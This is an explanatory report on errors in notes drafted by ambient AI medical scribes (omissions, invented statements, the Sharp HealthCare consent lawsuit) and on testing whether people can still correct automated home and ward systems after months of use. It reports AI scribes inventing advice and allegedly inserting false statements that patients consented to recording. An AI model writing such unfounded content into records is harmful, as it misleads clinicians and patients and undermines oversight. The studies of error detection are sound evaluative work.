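In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at the University of California, Davis, to check drafts from their own visits in 2024. The physicians assessed 356 drafts and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

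| Error | Example | Drafts affected | Drafts with a serious risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | A CT scan the clinician had discussed was missing | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented statement | Advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Wrong inclusion or attribution | A spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |

Invented details were less common than omissions but about twice as likely to be serious (22% versus 11%). Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained at least one serious error. The physicians in the pilot created 7,545 notes with the scribe, and at the same rate about 400 of those drafts would have contained at least one serious error.

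The true number of omissions was probably higher, because the physicians could report only what they noticed, typically about four hours after the visit. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) relied less on memory by using scripts. Medical residents and researchers read scripts based on 11 real visits aloud to two commercial scribes, and the residents then checked the 44 drafts. They found errors in 70% of the drafts, compared with about a third at Davis. Of the 127 errors, 88 were omissions and ten were additions. The two studies defined errors differently, so reliance on memory may not explain the whole gap.

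### Why omissions are harder to catch

A physician who reads an invented diagnosis in the record may recognise that it is wrong. But to notice that a symptom is missing, the physician has to remember the conversation without a prompt. Biro and colleagues point out that this is especially hard for physicians who review notes after seeing several more patients.

At the Davis rates, roughly 180 of every 1,000 drafts would contain an omission and 115 would contain an invention. If physicians caught 40% of the omissions and 80% of the inventions (both hypothetical rates), 108 signed notes would still contain an omission and 23 would still contain an invention.

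Some omissions are harmless. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports on software that drafts discharge notes without listening to a conversation. An audit of 50 drafts found six omissions. When six physicians wrote notes for the same cases by hand, they left out those items 21 times out of 36.

AI scribes omit information that only the patient could have supplied. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that patients' reported symptoms and social circumstances were among the most frequent omissions. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, give the example of breathlessness. If the note leaves it out, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it, and later notes, referrals and AI summaries can repeat the omission.

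### Does a signature amount to oversight?

Hospitals that use AI scribes expect clinicians to catch errors before signing. *From authoring to editing* argues that this works only if clinicians review the drafts and are competent at doing so, and that published research has not established either.

The nearest available measure of checking is how much physicians edit the drafts. In the vendor's figures for 960 notes at Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) untouched. Individual physicians changed an average of between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words. Medical Economics (2026) links the untouched notes to the temptation to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. That may be part of the reason, but physicians found no errors in about two thirds of the drafts they assessed, so a careful reader would also have left many notes unchanged. A low edit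 rate, like a low override rate, can therefore result from good drafts or poor checking.

Many clinicians make substantive corrections to AI-drafted notes. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 edited notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of the 713 passages clinicians had changed, 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders and 27% involved medication. In one example, "one pump" of an epilepsy drug became 500 mg. Other edits added detail, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", so an edit doesn't always mean the draft was wrong. The sample excluded unedited notes, and the comparison can't identify errors that clinicians missed.

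Nobody seems to have measured how many errors remain in these drafts after clinicians sign them. *For the record* cites research in which review reduced the share of dictated notes with significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is encouraging, but clinicians who dictate a note compose it themselves, so they know what it should contain. In the emergency department study, one draft described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the statement, and the least experienced left it in. A single error is too little evidence to estimate a general rate.

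A signature on an AI-drafted note shows who is responsible for it, but not that anyone checked it. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reports that mistakes in these notes are hard to detect and may lead to medical errors and lawsuits.

Clinicians may also lack the time to check drafts properly. TechTarget quotes a warning that employers who expect greater efficiency may give clinicians more work and less protected time for review. One extra minute of checking on each of 16 visits would use up the 16-minute saving in the Mass General Brigham study. A hospital should find out what share of errors its clinicians catch before it counts their signatures as oversight. It could do this by comparing signed notes with the audio or by planting errors in drafts.

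### What patients agree to

Whether patients agree to the software depends heavily on how much they hear about it. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, 84 patients (81.6%) consented after a brief description. When the description included the AI features, data storage and the companies involved, only 57 (55.3%) did.

In the Wisconsin trial, by contrast, 99.92% of patients consented and 22 declined. Trust in their own clinician may explain part of the difference. But patients in a consulting room also have to answer while their doctor waits, and if the explanation is short, near-universal agreement is weak evidence that they would still agree if they knew the details. Clinicians may not be able to supply those details, since many in the consent study were unsure how the companies stored or secured the data.

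Many patients would not be satisfied with signing a general agreement once. In *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, a survey of 54 people, 24 wanted clinicians to ask every time they used the software, and only six were content to agree once for all future visits.

Recording may also change what patients reveal. Some clinicians in the consent study thought patients might hold back sensitive information, and checking the record against the audio would not show what was left out. The concern is greatest in mental health care. CapRadio's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental health professionals at Kaiser, a large American health care provider, want more safeguards on its recording tool.

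### The case against Sharp HealthCare

Jose Saucedo says he learned only when he read his medical notes that a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego had recorded his July 2025 appointment. His lawsuit alleges that the Abridge app sent the audio to the company's servers, where employees could review it, and that Sharp never gave patients a chance to refuse (KPBS, 2025). It also alleges that the software added statements to charts saying that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when this had not happened.

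Saucedo filed the proposed class action in a California state court in late November 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports that he wants damages, a correction to his records and proper consent in future. The suit relies partly on California's all-party consent rule and, according to ArcaMax, cites damages of $5,000 per violation. Sharp said it could not comment on pending litigation. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no ruling, class certification or settlement, so the claims remain allegations.

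If the claim about the consent statements is true, it is also evidence that clinicians sign notes without checking every sentence. The clinician knew whether anyone had asked the patient for consent, so this error should have been among the easiest to catch. But people tend to stop reading a standard sentence that appears in every note.

Patients have since brought similar cases. TechTarget reports an April 2026 suit against two other Californian providers, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) covers another suit, under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin) describes a case against Dayton Children's Hospital, which allegedly let Abridge use recordings to improve its products.

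### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it can reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A link from each sentence to the audio | Inventions and wrong attributions | An omission has no sentence to link |
| Marked uncertainty | Words the software may have misheard | Errors the software does not flag |
| Audits of a sample of signed notes | All three kinds of error | Errors in every note outside the sample |
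| Patients reading their notes | Errors about what they said or did | Many patients may not read them |

Links from the draft to the transcript let clinicians quickly check a sentence they doubt, but they have to doubt it first. Developers could also use the links to highlight parts of the transcript that the draft doesn't use, so that clinicians could recognise an omission without having to remember it. However, much of the highlighted text would be small talk, and software that filtered it out might also hide a symptom that the draft had omitted.

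Marking words that the software transcribed with low confidence would help clinicians check a mumbled dose, but it would do little to help them spot a plausible diagnosis that the software had invented. Clinicians might also read the unmarked text less carefully.

Audits are the best way to learn how many errors survive. If 2% of signed notes contained a serious error, a random sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Afshar and Baumann warn that vendors can change the software without notice, so hospitals would need to repeat the audit. They would also have to keep the audio long enough to check the notes against it, which prolongs the privacy risk.

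Patients can sometimes catch what the clinician has forgotten, because they know which symptoms they mentioned and whether anyone asked for their consent. They are less likely to spot a wrong dose or a missing test, and by the time they read the note, other clinicians may have relied on it. They may also be unable to prove a mistake. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge treated exam-room audio as administrative material, like handwritten notes. A patient who disputes a signed note may therefore have only their memory as evidence, even while the recording still exists.

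## Testing whether people can still correct the system after months of use

A clinician who checks every line of an AI-drafted note in the first week may only glance at the notes before signing them six months later. Householders and nurses can become less careful too, so a test on installation day gives little idea of how well people will correct the system after months of use.

### How reliance grows

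The usual terms for this problem come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of research on people working with automation. *Use* is a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which can lead people to miss its failures. *Disuse* is neglecting it or using it too little, commonly because of false alarms.

Whether a person's behaviour counts as misuse or disuse depends on how well the automation works. The Dutch office workers' decision to switch off their automatic blinds was sensible if the blinds kept moving at the wrong times, but disuse if they worked well. Parasuraman and Riley used a fourth term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate work without properly considering how people will then perform. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

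Complacency usually means checking a system less than its error rate warrants, and people don't have to be lazy to fall into it. Suppose a check takes 5 seconds and always catches an error, while an uncaught error causes 300 seconds of trouble. Checking is worthwhile if more than one action in 60 is wrong (5 ÷ 300, or about 1.7%). If the system is wrong 2% of the time, people should keep checking. But if they check only now and then and notice 60% of the errors, the system seems to be wrong only 1.2% of the time, so stopping seems reasonable. Once they stop, they notice even fewer errors, and the system seems more reliable than before.

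People also forget how the controls work, because they stop using them. In the heating study by McAreavey and colleagues, participants edited their schedules 5.4 times on average in the first three weeks and not once in the next four. They probably had schedules that suited them, but by the following winter they might have had to learn the editor again. Interest in the Nest faded similarly.

Often only one person in a household knows the controls. In seven of the eight households where two people took part in the heating study, one was the main user and the other played a supporting role, for example using the app when the main user was unavailable. Youssef, Beruscha and Hornecker (2024), who studied 35 people in 16 shared smart homes, also distinguished between those who set up and maintained the technology and those who simply lived with it. Product design widens this gap. Zeng (2019) notes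 that smart home technology often suits households with several users poorly, and sometimes lacks features that would make it understandable and accessible to all of them. If the main user moves out or goes into hospital, the household may suddenly lose most of its ability to correct the system.

### What carries over from the cockpit

Much of the research on complacency concerns pilots. Bender (2025) still describes their behaviour in Parasuraman and Riley's terms, and warns that automation can lighten a pilot's work but also lead to complacency, a weaker grasp of the situation and the loss of manual flying skills.

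The same mechanism should apply in homes, since people have less reason to check a system after a long run of correct actions. Parasuraman and Riley list several factors that affect monitoring, including workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how conspicuously it displays its state. Workload and display make monitoring harder at home, because people are busy with dinner or children and the system's state is often in an app on somebody else's phone.

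Aviation's approach to training carries over much less to the home. Airlines train pilots, retest them in simulators and usually put a second pilot in the next seat. Even so, Casner (2019) recounts that early research found cockpit automation sometimes surprised pilots. Drivers, he notes, may get only some extra pages in the manual about which buttons to press and when the automation may not work as expected. Householders are unlikely to get more than that, and their guests get no instruction.

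People at home have the advantage of being able to feel a cold room. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had no such cue in 1995, when an automated navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before running aground. Lessons from cockpits and ships therefore apply most directly to actions that nobody can see or feel, such as storing a recording or writing a false line in a daily summary.

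### What households want to know after two years

*Evolving Needs in IoT Control and Accountability* (Jakobi, Stevens and colleagues, 2018) provides the longest field evidence. The researchers gave 12 households do-it-yourself smart home systems and studied for two years how people kept track of the systems. At first, people looked for detailed information on a web dashboard. Later they preferred phones and ambient displays, and paid attention only when something was going wrong, which the researchers call management by exception. People's privacy needs also changed during the study.

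The researchers concluded that a system's explanations of its behaviour should make sense socially rather than be technically complete, such as by referring to the household's activities and routines. "The heating started early because you usually get up at six" would do this better than a list of valve positions. An earlier 18-month study of 14 households, *The Catch(es) with Smart Home* (Jakobi, Ogonowski and colleagues, 2017), had recommended displays flexible enough to suit changing demands.

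Management by exception, or checking a system only when something seems wrong, is sensible because few people would want to read a dashboard every evening for years. But it catches only errors that attract attention. An ambient display that shows only what the software classes as unusual will never show an error that the software classes as normal. A developer could partly make up for this by showing the household one randomly chosen ordinary action a month and asking whether it was right.

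Twelve households are too few to show how common this change is. The study was also about what people wanted to know, so it doesn't estimate how many errors they missed once they stopped looking. It predates language-model agents, whose behaviour varies more than fixed rules do, which may give people reason to keep looking for longer.

### Why a low override rate is hard to read

As the correction chain implies, a low override rate may reflect satisfaction, unnoticed errors, resignation, or ignorance that a control exists.

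*Genie* (2016), a long-term comparison of physical and software thermostats in office buildings, shows that low use can be misleading. Most of the thermostats were rarely used, yet some thermostats changed their temperature settings wrongly without user input, causing significant discomfort and equipment damage. When occupants could report their comfort electronically, their reports exposed faults immediately. They did not abuse the wider control they were given, and it had little effect on energy use.

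Each pair of explanations needs a different extra measurement to separate them:

| Possible explanations | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction or unnoticed errors | Plant a harmless error and see whether anyone reports it |
| Satisfaction or resignation | Ask what people last wanted to change but left alone |
| Satisfaction or ignorance of the control | Ask people to change the setting, and time them |
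| Unnoticed errors or resignation | Ask for recent actions they disliked; resigned people can name some |
| Unnoticed errors or ignorance of the control | Point out a wrong action and watch whether they can reverse it |
| Resignation or ignorance of the control | Ask for a demonstration; resigned people can give one and explain why they stopped |

Some people don't correct a system because they don't realise that both automated and manual options are available. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) already listed this as one of three causes of poor decisions about automation. Resignation is harder to detect, because people may have given up on a control that works perfectly. *User Involvement in Training Smart Home Agents* separates control, how much a person can really change, from perceived control, how much they believe they can change. An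 evaluator should therefore ask people what would happen if they adjusted a control, and then have them adjust it.

App logs need similarly careful interpretation. Abbott (2023), who put smart devices into eight households, distinguishes checking a device's status from changing its settings. Someone who opens the app every day may be watching the system closely without ever correcting it.

All four explanations can be true in the same building, so evaluators should keep the results for different groups apart.

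### Ten homes with a faulty heating controller

The field study by McAreavey and colleagues is a good model for a test with planted faults. In early 2023, 18 people in ten English households used a smart radiator valve and a tablet app for seven weeks. The controller learned how warm people wanted the room at each energy price from the changes they made, as in Alan and colleagues' indirect learning design.

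For three weeks, people used the heating normally. The researchers then gave them half an hour of training, demonstrated one kind of fault and asked them to watch for more. Over the next four weeks, the researchers tampered with the controller in each home six times, without saying when, while the household expected to be in. They used three kinds of fault, all designed to make the room colder than it should have been. People wrote an online diary entry whenever they suspected a fault. Each household received £120 in vouchers for finishing and £10 for every fault it diagnosed correctly.

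Participants agreed on which faults were easiest to detect, and this depended on the evidence each fault left. Faults that left strange entries in the activity log were the most obvious. Others left no such entry, but participants could still see that the controller's model of their preferences had changed. The faults that were hardest to detect showed up as odd energy prices, and several participants missed them altogether.

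People tended to look only for the signs they already had in mind. One participant, Maya, said she wouldn't have considered something an attack unless it appeared in the log. Mara, who missed the price faults, said, "I guess I detected what I expected". Debora noticed something odd about the temperature but dismissed it because nothing else looked wrong.

Knowing how the controller worked helped participants tell faults from normal behaviour. Simone and Maya each caught a price fault by reasoning that the controller was responding correctly to a price that could not be right. Maya also avoided a false report when she found the target at about 15°C, which she would not normally choose. She checked a chart and saw that the controller had learned to set that temperature when the price was so high. Klara treated a dial in its red zone as proof of a fault, although other participants had realised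 that their own adjustments could put it there.

After weeks of ordinary use, people ranked the log second to last among six features of the app. When they were looking for faults, it became one of their main tools. The most detailed charts of what the controller had learned stayed at the bottom throughout. As Jakobi, Stevens and colleagues also found, most people wanted a record they could consult when something seemed wrong and had little interest in studying the model.

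Counting overrides alone would have been misleading. People adjusted the temperature about ten times a week during ordinary use, and about five times a week once the researchers began planting faults. Milder weather or fading novelty may explain some of the drop, but people had also switched to resetting what the controller had learned. The average number of single-profile resets rose from 0.7 in the first phase to 6.1 in the second. A reset erased useful lessons along with bad ones, and a participant called Ernesto stopped teaching the controller. In a log, this would have looked like satisfaction, but he said, "I gave up, because what's the point."

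McAreavey and colleagues give no overall detection rate, so their study provides no figure for the first link of the correction chain. Any such figure would probably have been too high for ordinary life, because the participants had seen a demonstration, expected faults and earned money for finding them. All of them were confident with technology, nearly all had degrees, and the researchers recruited nine of the ten households through personal networks. No more than two adults took part in each home, which left out the children and, in one flat, three flatmates. The study also lasted only seven weeks, which is too short to show what people forget in a year.

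### Working through the correction chain

An evaluator can plant faults in the system to measure each step people take to correct it. The figures below are invented, and they treat finding the control and using it as one step.

| Step | Share that succeeds | Wrong actions still on course for correction |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts wrongly | – | 1,000 |
| Someone notices | 60% | 600 |
| They trace the action to the system | 70% | 420 |
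| They find and use the right control | 80% | 336 |
| The override holds | 90% | 302 |

People do reasonably well at each step, but they correct only about 30% of the errors overall. Raising the share they notice to 90% would increase that to about 45%, while raising the tracing rate to 90% instead would increase it to 39%. Making every override hold would increase it only to 34%, so a company that spent its budget on a better override button would gain little here.

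The 45% depends on the newly noticed errors being as easy to trace as the others. They may be harder to trace if people had missed them because they were subtle. A notification that names the system as the cause would avoid this problem, since it would help people both notice and trace errors.

People can become much less able to correct a system even if no single step fails completely. If an owner at first notices 60% of errors, traces 62.5% of those to their source, and finds the right control for 80% of the ones they trace, they can correct 30% of all errors. If a year later they notice only 40% and find the right control for only 60%, while still tracing the same share, the total falls to 15%. For a visitor who notices 60% of errors but traces only 30% of those and finds the right control for 20% of the ones they trace, the total is about 4%.

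### A test procedure

1. Choose four to six harmless faults that people would notice in different ways. In a home, these might be a hall lamp that comes on at the wrong hour, a room that stays 1.5°C too cool for two hours, and a line in the daily summary about a parcel that never came.
2. Run the test in the second week, after three and six months, and then once a year. Repeat it when an update changes what the system does or how people control it, and when the main user leaves. Test the heating in winter.
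3. Test the main user, other residents and regular visitors separately, so that one expert doesn't cover for everyone else. In an office, include cleaners and people with no account. On a ward, include night staff and agency nurses, who may have had the least training and the fewest colleagues to ask.
4. For each fault, record which step of the chain failed and how long the others took. Don't ask about the fault until it is over, because the question would give it away.
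5. Include comparable periods with no planted fault, and count the reports from those as well. Otherwise, someone who reports everything will look like an excellent observer.

Ten homes with six faults each would give 60 results. If people corrected 30% of the faults, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. The real margin would be wider, because people in the same home tend to miss the same things. A trial of this size can reveal a step in the correction process that fails, but it can't establish that a system is safe.

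Evaluators should not plant faults in a real patient's monitoring. Instead, a colleague can get up from a spare bed, or the ward can send a test alert for an empty room, while someone outside the test responds to the real alarms. Evaluators should plant errors in AI-drafted medical notes only in copies that can never enter a patient's record.

### Results that should stop a deployment

Whether a correction rate is acceptable depends on the action. If a system takes 150 actions a day, gets 1% of them wrong, and people correct 30% of those errors, about one error a day goes uncorrected. Most households could live with that for lamps, but for the front door lock even one uncorrected error a year would be too many.

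For actions that could seriously hurt someone, a single planted fault that nobody catches in time should stop the deployment until the developer finds out why. The deployment should also stop if the system reverses an override that the person still wants, because that is a product defect that training users can't fix. It should stop, too, if the test finds a group of people, such as night staff or tenants, who can't halt an action that affects them or quickly reach somebody who can.

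If people correct half as many errors after six months as they did in the second week, the developer should pause any expansion and give the system less freedom, for instance by having it suggest schedule changes it used to make itself. Reminding people to pay attention is easier, but they would have to resist a habit of not checking that they formed because the system was reliable.

### The ethics of planting faults

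McAreavey and colleagues obtained approval from each university involved, and participants read an information sheet and signed a consent form. The researchers excluded households where anyone was vulnerable to changes in room temperature, and controlled one radiator instead of the central thermostat to limit harm. This caution also affected the results. Maya said she trusted the system more easily because a single radiator could not do much damage. Testing with harmless faults may therefore lead researchers to underestimate how carefully people would watch a dangerous system, while warning participants about the faults leads researchers to overestimate it.

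Evaluators have to warn people before causing faults in their homes, because doing so secretly would be wrong even if the faults were trivial. They can reduce the effect of the warning by asking for consent well in advance. People could agree to up to six harmless faults over the coming year, and most would probably stop looking for them by the third month. A flat payment would distort their behaviour less than a reward for each fault.

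Everyone a fault could affect should have the same choice, including cleaners and lodgers. The evaluator can postpone the fault if a guest who hasn't agreed is staying. Employees need further protection, because a nurse who misses a planted alert may fear for her job. The evaluator should report results by shift or ward, without names, and the employer should agree beforehand not to use them to discipline staff.

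Each fault should end by itself after a set time, and people should have a way to stop it sooner. Afterwards, the evaluator should explain what happened and restore the learned settings from a backup, so that nobody has to teach the system again as Ernesto did.

Participants also need a telephone number they can call to find out immediately whether a fault is part of the test. Without it, someone who finds the house freezing in January may assume the researchers caused it and wait for the heating to come back on.
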